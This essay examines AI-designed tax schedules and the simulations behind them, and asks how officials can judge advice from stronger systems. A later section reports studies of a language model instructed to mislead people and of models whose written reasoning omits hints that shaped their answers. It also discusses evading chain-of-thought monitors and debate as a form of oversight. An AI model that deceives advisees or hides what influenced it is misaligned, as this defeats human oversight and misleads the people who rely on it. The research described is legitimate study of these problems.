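The developers first tested the planner on a problem whose answer they knew. In this simpler economy, 100 workers each choose their hours once, and no worker's choice affects another's income. Saez's formula gives the best tax under these conditions, and the planner arrived at nearly the same rates and the same welfare. This check was valuable because Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning can settle on an inferior policy "without diagnostic indication". Rawat also finds that exact methods generally do at least as well on problems they can solve.

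No formula gives the best tax in the world of wood and stone. There the 2021 planner beat a tax based on Saez's formula by these margins:

| Objective | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted wellbeing | 8% | 2% |

The planner also did better than no tax and better than American federal rates in six test worlds, except for one in which it tied with the American rates. Zheng and colleagues averaged the results of five or ten training runs instead of reporting the best one, which reduces the part of the optimiser's curse that comes from luck. Averaging doesn't correct for a flaw in the simulated world, because the flaw would affect every run. The planner's lead over Saez's formula was smaller with ten workers than with four, and two population sizes are too few to show what would happen with millions.

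The workers learned to avoid tax, which nobody had programmed them to do. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10 per cent on all other income. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 59 coins a year, or 118 over the two years. If she earns 300 coins in one year and nothing in the next, she pays only 78. The best-paid workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes in this way. They didn't do so under the American rates, which rise with income and so penalise uneven earnings. A planner that trains alongside such workers has to find rates that still perform well when workers shift their income like this.

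### A schedule with a hump in the middle

With four workers, the 2021 planner set its highest marginal tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on incomes from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. The brackets copy American ones, with one coin for every $1,000, so a person earning $100,000 would pay more tax on the next dollar than a person earning $400,000. Most people would find this counterintuitive, and many would find it abhorrent.

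Zheng and colleagues write that the complexity of their simulated economies makes it "not possible to provide an intuitive explanation of these AI tax schedules". Selbst and Barocas would call such a schedule nonintuitive rather than inscrutable, because anyone can read its seven tax rates, although the learning process that produced them is too long to follow.

An economist could still explain part of the hump. A high rate on middle incomes also collects money from everyone who earns more, without reducing what they keep from an extra coin. If the rate is 50 per cent on income between 40 and 160 coins, a worker who earns 300 coins pays 60 coins on that band whether or not she builds another house. The rate does discourage workers whose incomes fall inside the band, so a hump is most useful when few incomes fall there.

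Trade is another reason. When the tax on incomes from 204 to 510 coins went up, the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither had an income close to 204 coins. Only the most skilled worker paid the tax, and she responded by buying less wood and stone, so the price fell. Under the planner's schedule, the less skilled workers earned 9 per cent more from trade, and 46 per cent more money passed from the most skilled worker to the others.

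An official could investigate whether highly paid people in a real economy support others' wages in this way. But the low rates on high incomes may also result from the simulation having only four workers. If only one of them earns enough to be in a bracket, the planner's problem resembles the case where the single highest earner should face a zero rate, which hardly matters in a large population. We can't tell from the schedule alone how much of the low rate comes from trade and how much from the small number of workers.

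### What the change of shape means

The 2020 planner also set taxes for four workers, but its main schedule taxed incomes above 510 coins at a higher rate than either the American schedule or Saez's formula, and incomes from 160 to 510 coins at a lower rate. In the 2021 version, the planner raised the rates on the first, third and fourth brackets as it learned and kept the others, including the top rate, low.

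The two versions differ in more than the tax schedule. In 2020, the program assigned skills and starting places at random, and the main training phase lasted 400 million steps. In 2021, each worker started in a corner that depended on skill, and training lasted a billion steps. Incomes also rarely reached the top bracket in 2021, so quite different top rates would probably have had little effect on the planner's score.

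Zheng and colleagues had also found the hump before 2021, in a schedule with high rates between 39 and 160 coins. They named this schedule "Camelback" and used it in a trial with human players, after picking it from several that did at least as well as the older taxes. The 2020 search had therefore produced at least two different shapes that scored well. If a search does this, a government may lose little by choosing the schedule its citizens dislike least, so it should ask for all the good schedules and not only the highest-scoring one.

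The shape of the tax schedule also varied between worlds in the 2021 version. In one set of worlds, water separates ten workers into two groups, and only the northern group can reach both wood and stone. When the two most skilled workers were in the north, the planner that maximised equality times productivity taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins less heavily than incomes below 84. When they weren't, it taxed the higher incomes more heavily. Zheng and colleagues regard such differences as evidence that the system adapts to its circumstances. They may be right, but a real tax office would then need to know the equivalent of where the most skilled workers live, and a mistake could reverse the advice. Applying each world's schedule in the other worlds would show how much harm such a mistake does.

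The same team tried simpler planners in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, which simulates the American response to COVID-19. These planners follow a rule with a fixed weight for each input, so a reader can see what drives the policy. The best rules responded strongly to changes in recovery and vaccination rates, and they still did well when the simulation's infection rates were too high or too low. The paper also cautions against relying on explanations of more complex planners, because a plausible explanation can fail in new conditions. The same caution applies to the explanations of the hump until someone tests them.

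### When the measured elasticity is the wrong one to use

To find an elasticity for Saez's formula, the developers ran the four-worker economy under flat taxes at many rates, recorded the total income each time, and got an estimate of 0.87. They then tried a range of other values in the formula and ran the economy under each resulting tax. Welfare was highest with an elasticity of about 3.

With the American value of 1.5 for the parameter a and no weight on top earners' extra income, the formula gives a top rate of 43 per cent for an elasticity of 0.87 and 18 per cent for an elasticity of 3. An economist who estimated the elasticity with a standard method and put it into this standard formula would have set taxes much too high for the simulated world.

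Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to trade. The formula assumes that taxing one worker leaves the others' incomes unchanged, which is false when that worker buys their wood. An elasticity of 3 offsets this error by lowering the rates, so it doesn't measure more accurately how workers respond. The flat taxes may also have hidden some avoidance, because moving income between years saves nothing if all income is taxed at the same rate.

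The mismatch also affects how impressive the planner's results are. In 2020, the planner beat Saez's formula by 16 per cent on equality times productivity, but the formula used an elasticity estimated from the simulated workers' incomes. In 2021, the developers gave the formula the best elasticity they could find, and the planner's lead was 12 per cent. Other changes to the simulation may explain some of the difference. The 2021 comparison is fairer to the formula, but the 2020 one is closer to what a finance ministry could do, since no country can test a range of elasticities on its population to find the best one.

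### Language models as taxpayers and planners

More recent simulations use language models instead of programs that start with no knowledge. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over 120 months. A language model decides how much each household works and spends, and another sets the taxes. The tax-setting model's schedule did no better than the alternatives for the first 40 months, but scored highest on equality multiplied by productivity over the last 40. Inflation was about 8 per cent under its taxes and lower under a tax based on Saez's formula.

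Productivity was lowest without taxes in TaxAgent, but always highest without them in the AI Economist. This may be partly because TaxAgent includes consumer demand and unemployment, and unemployment exceeded 10 per cent when there were no taxes. In the AI Economist, a builder can always sell another house at the same price. Wang and colleagues consider the TaxAgent result more realistic. An official who consulted both systems would get opposite answers about whether taxes lower productivity, and would need evidence from outside the simulations to choose between them.

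TaxAgent's planner also has no precise objective. Its instructions mention equality and productivity, and the language model decides how to balance them. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage and describe the model as reflecting a "superposition of social consciousness", but it makes the planner's rates harder to evaluate. Critics can say which number they dispute behind Diamond and Saez's 73 per cent, but they cannot find out what weight TaxAgent's planner gave to equality.

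In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated up to 100 workers, each with skills drawn from American census data and a written personal description. The workers chose their weekly hours, and a language model adjusted the tax rates once a simulated year. According to the paper's summary, the model improves on Saez's solution, but in the detailed results this depends on the version of that solution. With seven brackets, the model raised welfare by 93 per cent compared with American rates, while a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent.

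Karten and colleagues tuned that schedule by varying the rates around the planner's own answer and keeping the best result. This simple search found a schedule that scored about 10 per cent higher than the machine's recommendation. An evaluator can always run the same test, which can prove that a schedule isn't the best but can't prove that it is. The planner also did worse than Saez's formula in a version with three brackets.

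Both gains over the American rates look very large, but they depend on how the simulation measures wellbeing. A language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfied workers lose wellbeing. The researchers made this penalty large enough that a mismatch in a single bracket halves a worker's wellbeing. One prompt describes an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. Some of the gain may therefore come from pleasing characters whose opinions were written into the prompts.

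The results also depended on details of the setup. When Karten and colleagues removed the instruction to stay with tax schedules that had worked well from the prompt, welfare dropped from 85 per cent of the best achievable level to 63 per cent. Welfare was 62 per cent of that level when the tax year lasted 8 steps and 90 per cent when it lasted 128, because the shorter year gave workers too little time to adjust before the planner judged the results. Before trusting a recommended tax, an official should know whether rewording the prompt would change it.

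### From simulated taxpayers to real ones

The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in the 1970s that data on how people behaved under an old policy may be a poor guide to how they will behave under a new one. Zheng and colleagues argue that the AI Economist avoids this problem because its workers learn new behaviour whenever the taxes change. But the workers can learn only what the programmers made possible. They can shift income between years, but they can't emigrate, hide income, set up a company or lobby for an exemption. TaxAgent's households choose only how much to work and spend. Because the missing responses can't affect a planner's results in the simulation, the planner may recommend a tax that would drive real people abroad.

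Researchers can't easily tell how far a simulation is from reality. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) notes that they can't measure the accuracy of a predicted policy effect in the usual way, because nobody observes what would have happened under policies a government didn't adopt. Many researchers use a weaker test, which is whether the simulated behaviour looks plausible. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour, 15 of which relied entirely on this test.

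GPS-Bench compares language models' predictions about policies with the public record. It contains 1,233 laws, rules and other policy documents, including the American controls of October 2022 on exports of advanced chips to China. For 679 policy cases, human annotators recorded who was affected and how. A model receives only information from before each decision and must predict whether the measure passes, which of 34 kinds of organisation or group it affects, and whether it helps or harms them. The training cases date from before 2024 and the test cases from 2024 onwards, so the model can't repeat outcomes it learned in training.

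Le and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on these records best predicted who gains and who loses. Giving each affected group its own simulated agent did not improve the predictions, even when the agents could communicate, but it did give a more detailed account of how groups might form coalitions. A simulation with negotiating agents may therefore look more realistic than a single model's forecast without being more accurate.

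GPS-Bench is a clear improvement on judging by plausibility, but it would help only a little with a strange tax. It scores the direction of an effect but not its size, which matters because a tax that costs carers £10 a year is very different from one that costs them £1,000. It also tests only policies that people have proposed, whereas a search through billions of tax schedules is likely to pick one unlike any of them, and past accuracy is a weaker guide for such a schedule.

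Some simulations estimate how harmful an outcome seems to people instead of predicting a policy's actual effects. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, which describes the search through two billion packages of measures, a language model rewrites a short story about a future harm as if the measures were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ordinary people's ratings, then judges how severe and widespread the harm still seems. The paper states explicitly that this measures perceived harm, so a package can win because it leads to a reassuring story, much like Armstrong's marketing worlds. The result also depends on the weights given to harm reduction, cost and public support. With equal weights, the search selects a few cheap and popular measures, but it selects many more when harm reduction counts most.

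### Conditions for using simulations in policy

Luo and colleagues argue that governments need firm rules before they rely on simulations in which language models stand in for people. They worry about both error and misuse. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services, or help it find the most effective way to drive immigrants out. A more accurate simulation would make such misuse more dangerous, so better engineering can't solve both problems.

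They propose three preconditions. Governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, simulate people without their participation, or use simulations for which nobody is accountable. Participation has to begin before anyone builds the model, when people can still influence which scenarios and outcomes it covers. Accountability requires a public record of who made each important choice, validation that the commissioning body doesn't control, and a formal way for affected people to challenge the result.

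The carers' tax from the previous section shows why involving the people affected could improve a model. The machine predicted that few carers would work less if their tax rose. Carers might reply that they already turn down shifts whenever the pay barely covers a replacement at home. Historical data may not show this if carers have never faced a special tax, but carers could quickly point it out.

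However, Luo and colleagues go too far when they say that any divergence between a model and a community's reports is a failure of the model. People know their own lives well, but they may know little about the combined effect of everyone's choices. The drivers in Braess's example could describe their own commutes perfectly and still be wrong about what closing the shortcut would do. If a community's reports always prevailed, a simulation could never correct a mistaken belief. It would be better to treat a divergence as a reason to investigate both the model and the reports.

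Simulation developers had already accepted parts of this argument. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2020 that somebody could manipulate a future version of the AI Economist to increase inequality and hide behind its results. They asked that outsiders be able to inspect the code of any simulation used as a basis for policy. Karten and colleagues record all their agents' actions so that others can audit them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* takes its candidate measures from members of the public and says that simulations should "support, never replace" decision-makers.

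These safeguards don't settle a disagreement about evidence. Le and colleagues say a simulation must match the public record. Luo and colleagues reply, in effect, that for marginalised groups the record is partly a product of discrimination. If a tax office has audited one group more than others, a simulation that reproduces the group's recorded offences may be reproducing the effect of the extra audits. So matching the record, though necessary for some purposes, can't show that the simulation treats the group correctly.

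Strict preconditions also have a drawback, because a ministry has to set taxes whether or not it uses a simulation, and the judgement or simple spreadsheet it uses instead may face no such conditions. Luo and colleagues would exclude a group from a simulation's scope if the required validation is impossible, but this could leave officials with even less information about how a tax affects that group. The requirements make most sense where a simulation would strongly influence the decision. Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt these tools slowly, partly because elected politicians worry about having to defend decisions that they can't trace. They see the delay as a chance to agree on rules before a visible failure damages trust, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged trust in nuclear power.

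### Which sources of surprise a simulation can rule out

A ministry that receives the schedule with the hump and wants to know why it looks wrong can most easily check whether the search exploited an error. Such an error becomes unlikely if the planner matches known answers in simple economies and its schedule scores well in a second simulation that another team built independently.

A wrong model is harder to rule out. The ministry could add more workers, let them emigrate, or change how readily they respond to taxes, and see whether the hump remains. If it disappears when there are 10,000 workers, it was probably an artefact of the small population. If it remains after every change, the result doesn't depend on those assumptions. But every version of the simulation may still lack something that matters in the real economy, and the ministry can only discover that from evidence about real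 taxpayers.

Simulations can sometimes show that people are wrong about a policy's effects. The fall in the price of wood disproves the belief that a tax on the highest incomes can never hurt people with the lowest, but it doesn't show that such a tax hurts them in any actual country. To show that, the ministry would have to measure how much the incomes of the poor depend on what the rich buy.

Outsiders can also partly inspect the adviser's aim. With the code, another team can confirm that the planner maximised the stated objective, and can replace that objective to see which parts of the tax schedule change. The AI Economist's two objectives led to similar schedules with four workers but different ones with ten. Officials can learn from such a difference that their choice of objective matters, but not which objective to choose or whether somebody picked one to get a particular result.

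A simulation can't establish whether people would revise their values on reflection, or whether the objective omits something they care about. In the AI Economist, effort lowers the workers' utility, but a planner that maximises equality times productivity doesn't count that loss, and the workers can't object. Workers simulated by language models can object, and in the LLM Economist they can also vote. In one run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other as planner and left the third about 25 per cent worse off. But these workers' opinions come from prompts and training data, so a ministry can only find out what its citizens would object to by asking them.

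## Experiments on people judging advice from a stronger system

Researchers have tested machine-designed rules and machine advice on thousands of volunteers. In some experiments, people spent a few minutes under a rule, and the researchers measured the results or held a vote. In others, people had to decide whether to believe a better-informed adviser. Most participants could say which rule they preferred after trying it, but they were often bad at telling good advice from bad.

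### The AI Economist's tax on human players

Zheng and colleagues tested the Camelback schedule, which has high rates on middle incomes, on Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Groups of four played the building game for five minutes under each of four systems, in random order: no tax, US federal rates, a tax based on Saez's formula, and Camelback. Each player earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that rose with their character's wellbeing, so the taxes affected their pay.

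In the first batch of 57 games, Camelback scored about as well as Saez's formula and the American rates on equality multiplied by productivity. Only its lead over no tax was statistically significant. In the second batch of 68 games, Camelback beat all three alternatives on weighted wellbeing, which gives more weight to players with fewer coins. This is encouraging because nobody had retrained the planner for human players.

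But the researchers changed the game in ways that limit what the trial can show. They removed trading because players couldn't use any of the trading interfaces tested, so the trial can't test the idea that a tax on skilled workers affects poorer ones through the price of wood. They also cut the bracket thresholds to a third, since people earned less than the programs had. They showed players how many more houses were worth building in the current tax year, which made the results less variable but pushed people towards the calculating behaviour that the simulation assumes.

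Even so, players did things the simulated workers hadn't, such as blocking others from wood and stone or trapping them in corners. Zheng and colleagues also dropped 14 games in which total income was below 1,000 coins, because connection problems or idle players seemed to have spoiled them. Dropping games with broken connections is reasonable, but a tax that discouraged people from building would also lower total income, so the rule could have removed evidence against a tax schedule.

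The trial measured success by the same kind of objective the planner used and didn't ask players to choose a tax. The exit survey asked about their strategies and what had confused them. Camelback could therefore have done well even if most players disliked it.

### Voting on rules that a machine designed

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used votes as the objective. In its game, developed mostly at the AI company DeepMind, one of four players receives 10 coins each round and the other three receive an equal or smaller amount. Everyone keeps some coins and puts the rest into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent before a rule divides it among the players.

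Suppose the three poorer players receive 2 coins each and contribute both, while the rich player contributes 5 out of 10. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three standard rules would divide it like this:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to the coins a player contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins a player contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

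The last rule rewards poor players for giving all they have, but the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5. In the experiment, poor players quickly learned to contribute more under this rule but rich players didn't, which left less money to share.

Koster and colleagues trained programs to imitate how people played and voted, then used a planner to search for the rule that won the most simulated votes. New groups of people played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for a final paid game. The planner's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against payment by number of coins contributed, and 54.5 per cent against payment by the fraction of their own coins that players contributed. But in the most unequal games, it did no better than payment by fraction. The planner's rule resembled payment by fraction but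 paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half their coins.

Koster and colleagues also trained a planner on programs that simply maximised their own winnings. In unequal games, this planner paid mostly the three poor players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and even the poor players suffered. Of 736 people who tried both planners, 57 per cent preferred the one trained on imitations of real players. Both planners had the same objective, so the fault lay in the model of how people behave. The AI Economist's simulated workers also maximise their own reward, which is a reason to doubt its tax schedules until people have tried them.

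The planner also beat human designers. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In a test with 244 new players, 63 per cent preferred the planner's rule to the human designers' rules. The designers had given poor players too little credit for contributing generously from the little they had. This test covered only games in which the rich player received 10 coins and the others received 4.

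The players knew the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B" and learned how each worked by playing under it. They might have rejected the winning rule if they had read a description of it or known that a machine had designed it. Majority voting also has a weakness here, since three poor players can outvote one rich one. Koster and colleagues suggest building protections for minorities into the objective, as many countries do in their laws.

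### An adviser that is always wrong

Players in the sharing game see their winnings after every round, whereas a minister must judge a recommendation before any results arrive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model, which tried to persuade them of an answer the researchers had assigned it. For some students the model was right about the first four questions, and for others it was wrong about all four. The table gives the percentage who then accepted its answer to the fifth, on which it always disagreed with them.

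| Student's view on the fifth question | Told the right answer after each question? | Adviser had been right | Adviser had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers trusted the bad adviser less, although most of those who were unsure still followed it after it made four errors in a row. Students who didn't learn the answers followed the two advisers about equally, at 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

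Even without feedback, the students said that the bad adviser made more mistakes than the good one, but they still followed it. When the adviser argued with students who felt sure of their answers, it was more persuasive if it was right. So people who already know something about a subject can detect some falsehoods, but people need an adviser most when they know little.

Even the students who saw the right answers couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. They thought honest errors were about as likely as instructions to mislead them, when in fact somebody had instructed the model to mislead them. The cause matters in policy because a better model would address honest errors, but policymakers would need a different adviser if theirs served another aim.

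The conversations were short, about a minute long in the first experiment, and the students weren't allowed to look anything up. A finance ministry has weeks and a staff of economists to assess a recommendation. The experiment shows how little people can learn from talking to an adviser, and officials who consult other sources should do better.

### Whether an opponent helps

A second system that argues the other side might help people judge advice when they rarely learn the right answer in time. Experiments on debate have compared this arrangement with a single adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

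Early results were mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about a text. Debates did help in later experiments in which the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't. In one of these, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after a debate and 60 per cent without help. But another 2024 study found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judges answer alone. Policy disputes contain both kinds of question. Some depend on reports that a debater has read and the judge hasn't, while others, such as what a tax rate should be, have no answer in any text.

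Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already held strong views. They asked 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims as true or false. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while accuracy with a single adviser was about 60 per cent. In 140 sessions where the single adviser was wrong and the judge was initially right, judges abandoned the right answer about half the time. When the adviser was right and the judge was initially wrong, the judge switched to the right answer in 75 per cent of sessions. Judges therefore had some ability to tell good arguments from bad, but it was weak. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over a single adviser was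 larger for the mainstream group, because the single adviser made them less accurate. For sceptics, the advantage wasn't statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people, on subjects such as supersonic airliners that few of them knew well. About half began with a false belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read either a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or advice from a single adviser, and chose again. With debate, accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent, which is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With a single adviser, it fell slightly, from 51 to 49 per cent. The debate figures match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, so the main result reflects a net change of 15 people.

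When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. These results give some support to Irving and colleagues' 2018 suggestion to use several judges, but they also suggest that the judges should vote before they confer.

A government that received thousands of recommendations might want cheaper AI systems to judge the debates. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the much smaller Gemma 3's from 72 to 48 per cent. Weak judges may need a different format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest AI judges did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate,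 but stronger judges did slightly worse.

Oversight can also become less reliable as the gap in ability between judge and adviser grows. In a 2024 experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four games. At a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often of the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. If this pattern holds for policy, debate would be least reliable for the recommendations that people find hardest to judge.

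### What makes an argument persuasive

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion about actual policies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals and were paid for about eight hours of research on them.

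Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points and the AI systems by about 13. These effects faded, and after five to ten months only about 2 of the AI systems' 13 points remained. Coaching the debaters with the system that had beaten them made no clear difference. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, an AI system increased the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7.

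The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more material. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a system to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The number of claims affected people much more than whether the claims were true. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. A minister who receives a forty-page defence of a strange tax could therefore find it convincing because it is long. A two-page limit would reduce this effect but wouldn't ensure that the remaining claims were true.

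### Why a convincing explanation is not a check

A check must be able to fail. The multipliers in the subsidy example are a check, because if another split scored more than 11, no valid multipliers could have produced a ceiling of 11. An explanation from a capable language model is not a check in this sense, because the model could have written an equally good one for the opposite conclusion. GPT-4.5 did this when Jones and colleagues assigned its answers in advance.

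In the same study, some students received only a hint that gave the adviser's answer, while others had a conversation in which the adviser argued for it. When the adviser's answer was wrong and students had been confident in the right one, 17 per cent switched after a hint and 42 per cent after a conversation. Bansal and colleagues similarly found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), which tested simpler systems, that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

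Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

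Chen and colleagues tested the same idea on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to the questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was often longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may mention such hints more or less often.

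A model's stated reasoning may still reveal a mistake or a hidden aim when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. Emmons and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that the steps are harder to fake in such cases. But if the steps don't mention an influence, that is weak evidence that the influence was absent.

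An official can use the same method as these experiments. Suppose a language model recommends a top tax rate of 40 per cent, and its instructions include a sentence stating that the minister favours 40. The official can delete that sentence, run the model several more times and compare the results. If the recommendation changes to 55, the minister's preference was influencing it, regardless of the reasons the model gave. This method detects only the influences that the official thinks to test.

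### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People may be able to learn enough from a stronger system to judge its advice for themselves. Schut and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that guided its choice of moves. They kept those that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples.

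Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these ideas. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and the variations it considered, without an explanation in words. When they tried a new set of positions, all four chose AlphaZero's move more often than before.

Four people are a very small sample, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's help. The four were also among the best players in the world, so ordinary players might have learned nothing. Still, the study suggests that experts can learn some ideas that no person had thought of.

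An economist could try the same thing with a tax planner by studying twenty of its schedules and then trying to predict its schedule for an economy she hadn't seen. If she succeeded, the schedules would no longer be mysterious to her, but she might only have learned to reproduce the planner's mistakes. This is less of a worry for chess players, because a program that keeps winning must be choosing good moves.

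### When people overrule a better adviser

Governments usually promise that a person will make the final decision. This would improve decisions if people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, but the evidence is discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone.

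Whether people and an AI system did better together than either did alone depended on which was more accurate to begin with. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The system's advice helped people, but they sometimes overruled it when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. People who were more accurate than the system could tell when to ignore it. Across the experiments, explaining the system's advice to people made no significant difference.

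Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between 2020 and 2023, and most of the AI systems in them were much weaker than today's. A later test gives little sign that better systems solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues had participants discuss a debate with two language models, one on each side, participants' accuracy rose from 54 to 57 per cent, which could be due to chance.

These averages seem to favour leaving decisions to the better system, which would be sensible for hotel reviews because a review is either fake or genuine and everyone wants the same answer. But if a tax planner leaves out fairness to carers, an official who overrules it may improve the policy while lowering the planner's score. An experiment that measured success by that score would count this as a human error.

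### From quizzes to taxes

Nearly all these experiments needed questions with known answers. Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, feedback may come late, depend on many other causes, or never come, as with some political questions. So for most tax recommendations, the relevant results are those from students who were never told the right answers.

People can check some parts of a recommendation against what happens. If a machine predicts that a new tax will raise £2 billion in its first year, the ministry will soon know whether it did, and can adjust how much it trusts the next revenue forecast. But a good record on next year's revenue is only weak evidence for a prediction that few companies will leave over the next decade, and no evidence on whether carers should pay more than other people.

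Even a perfect experiment on debate would be hard to interpret on that last question. Suppose 100 people read a debate about the carers' tax and 20 change their minds in favour of the tax. With a factual claim, researchers could look up the answer and count how many of the 20 had moved towards it. They can't do that for the tax, so the 20 may have corrected a mistake or given up a sound objection.

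The findings about persuasion apply more easily to policy recommendations because they don't depend on knowing the right answer. Hackenburg and colleagues used real policy questions and measured only whether people changed their minds. Their participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and an experienced official might be harder to persuade. But the evidence that AI systems can change people's views on policy is stronger than the evidence that people can tell when they should change their views.

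Votes like those in the Democratic AI experiment don't need an answer key either, because they measure what people prefer after trying both options. Their main limit is scale. The game took under half an hour, each player could see what everyone else had contributed, and nobody could leave for a group with a better rule. A real tax may take years to show its effects, and by then some of the people who disliked it most may have moved away and lost their vote.

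## Surveys of what the public would accept

Researchers can survey thousands of people about a tax that no government has enacted. Economists have used surveys to find out whether the public shares the objectives in their formulas, and other researchers have asked people whether they would let a computer govern them. Both questions matter when a machine recommends a strange policy, because people may reject the policy itself or the machine's right to choose it.

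### What people think taxes are for

Mankiw and Weinzierl left readers to choose between the utilitarian objective and their own dislike of the height tax. Weinzierl later surveyed Americans in *The Promise of Positive Optimal Taxation* (2014), and most rejected what utilitarian theory implies for several features of tax policy, including whether taxes should depend on traits such as height. They preferred policies based at least partly on equal sacrifice, the older principle that paying tax should reduce everyone's wellbeing by the same amount.

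Equal sacrifice and utilitarianism can give very different taxes. Suppose one person earns $40,000, another earns $160,000, and the government needs $40,000. If losing 1 per cent of income hurts everyone equally, equal sacrifice requires both to pay 20 per cent, which leaves them with $32,000 and $128,000. A utilitarian who could ignore the effect of taxes on work would leave each with $80,000. Most of Weinzierl's respondents wanted something in between, so a machine that followed either principle alone would disappoint them.

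Their answers don't show whether people object to transferring money to short people, as Mankiw and Weinzierl guessed, or to using height to set taxes. To test this, a survey would have to describe to some people the $4,500 height tax and to others the tiny one that leaves nobody worse off, then compare how many in each group object.

People might also reject utilitarian taxes because they believe high earners worked for their money. Weinzierl (2016), in *Popular Acceptance of Inequality due to Brute Luck*, therefore asked about inequality that comes from chance alone. If two people do the same work, and pure luck gives one $90,000 and the other $30,000, standard tax theory would give each $60,000, since nobody's effort depends on the outcome. A large share of respondents, and in some cases a large majority, resisted full equalisation.

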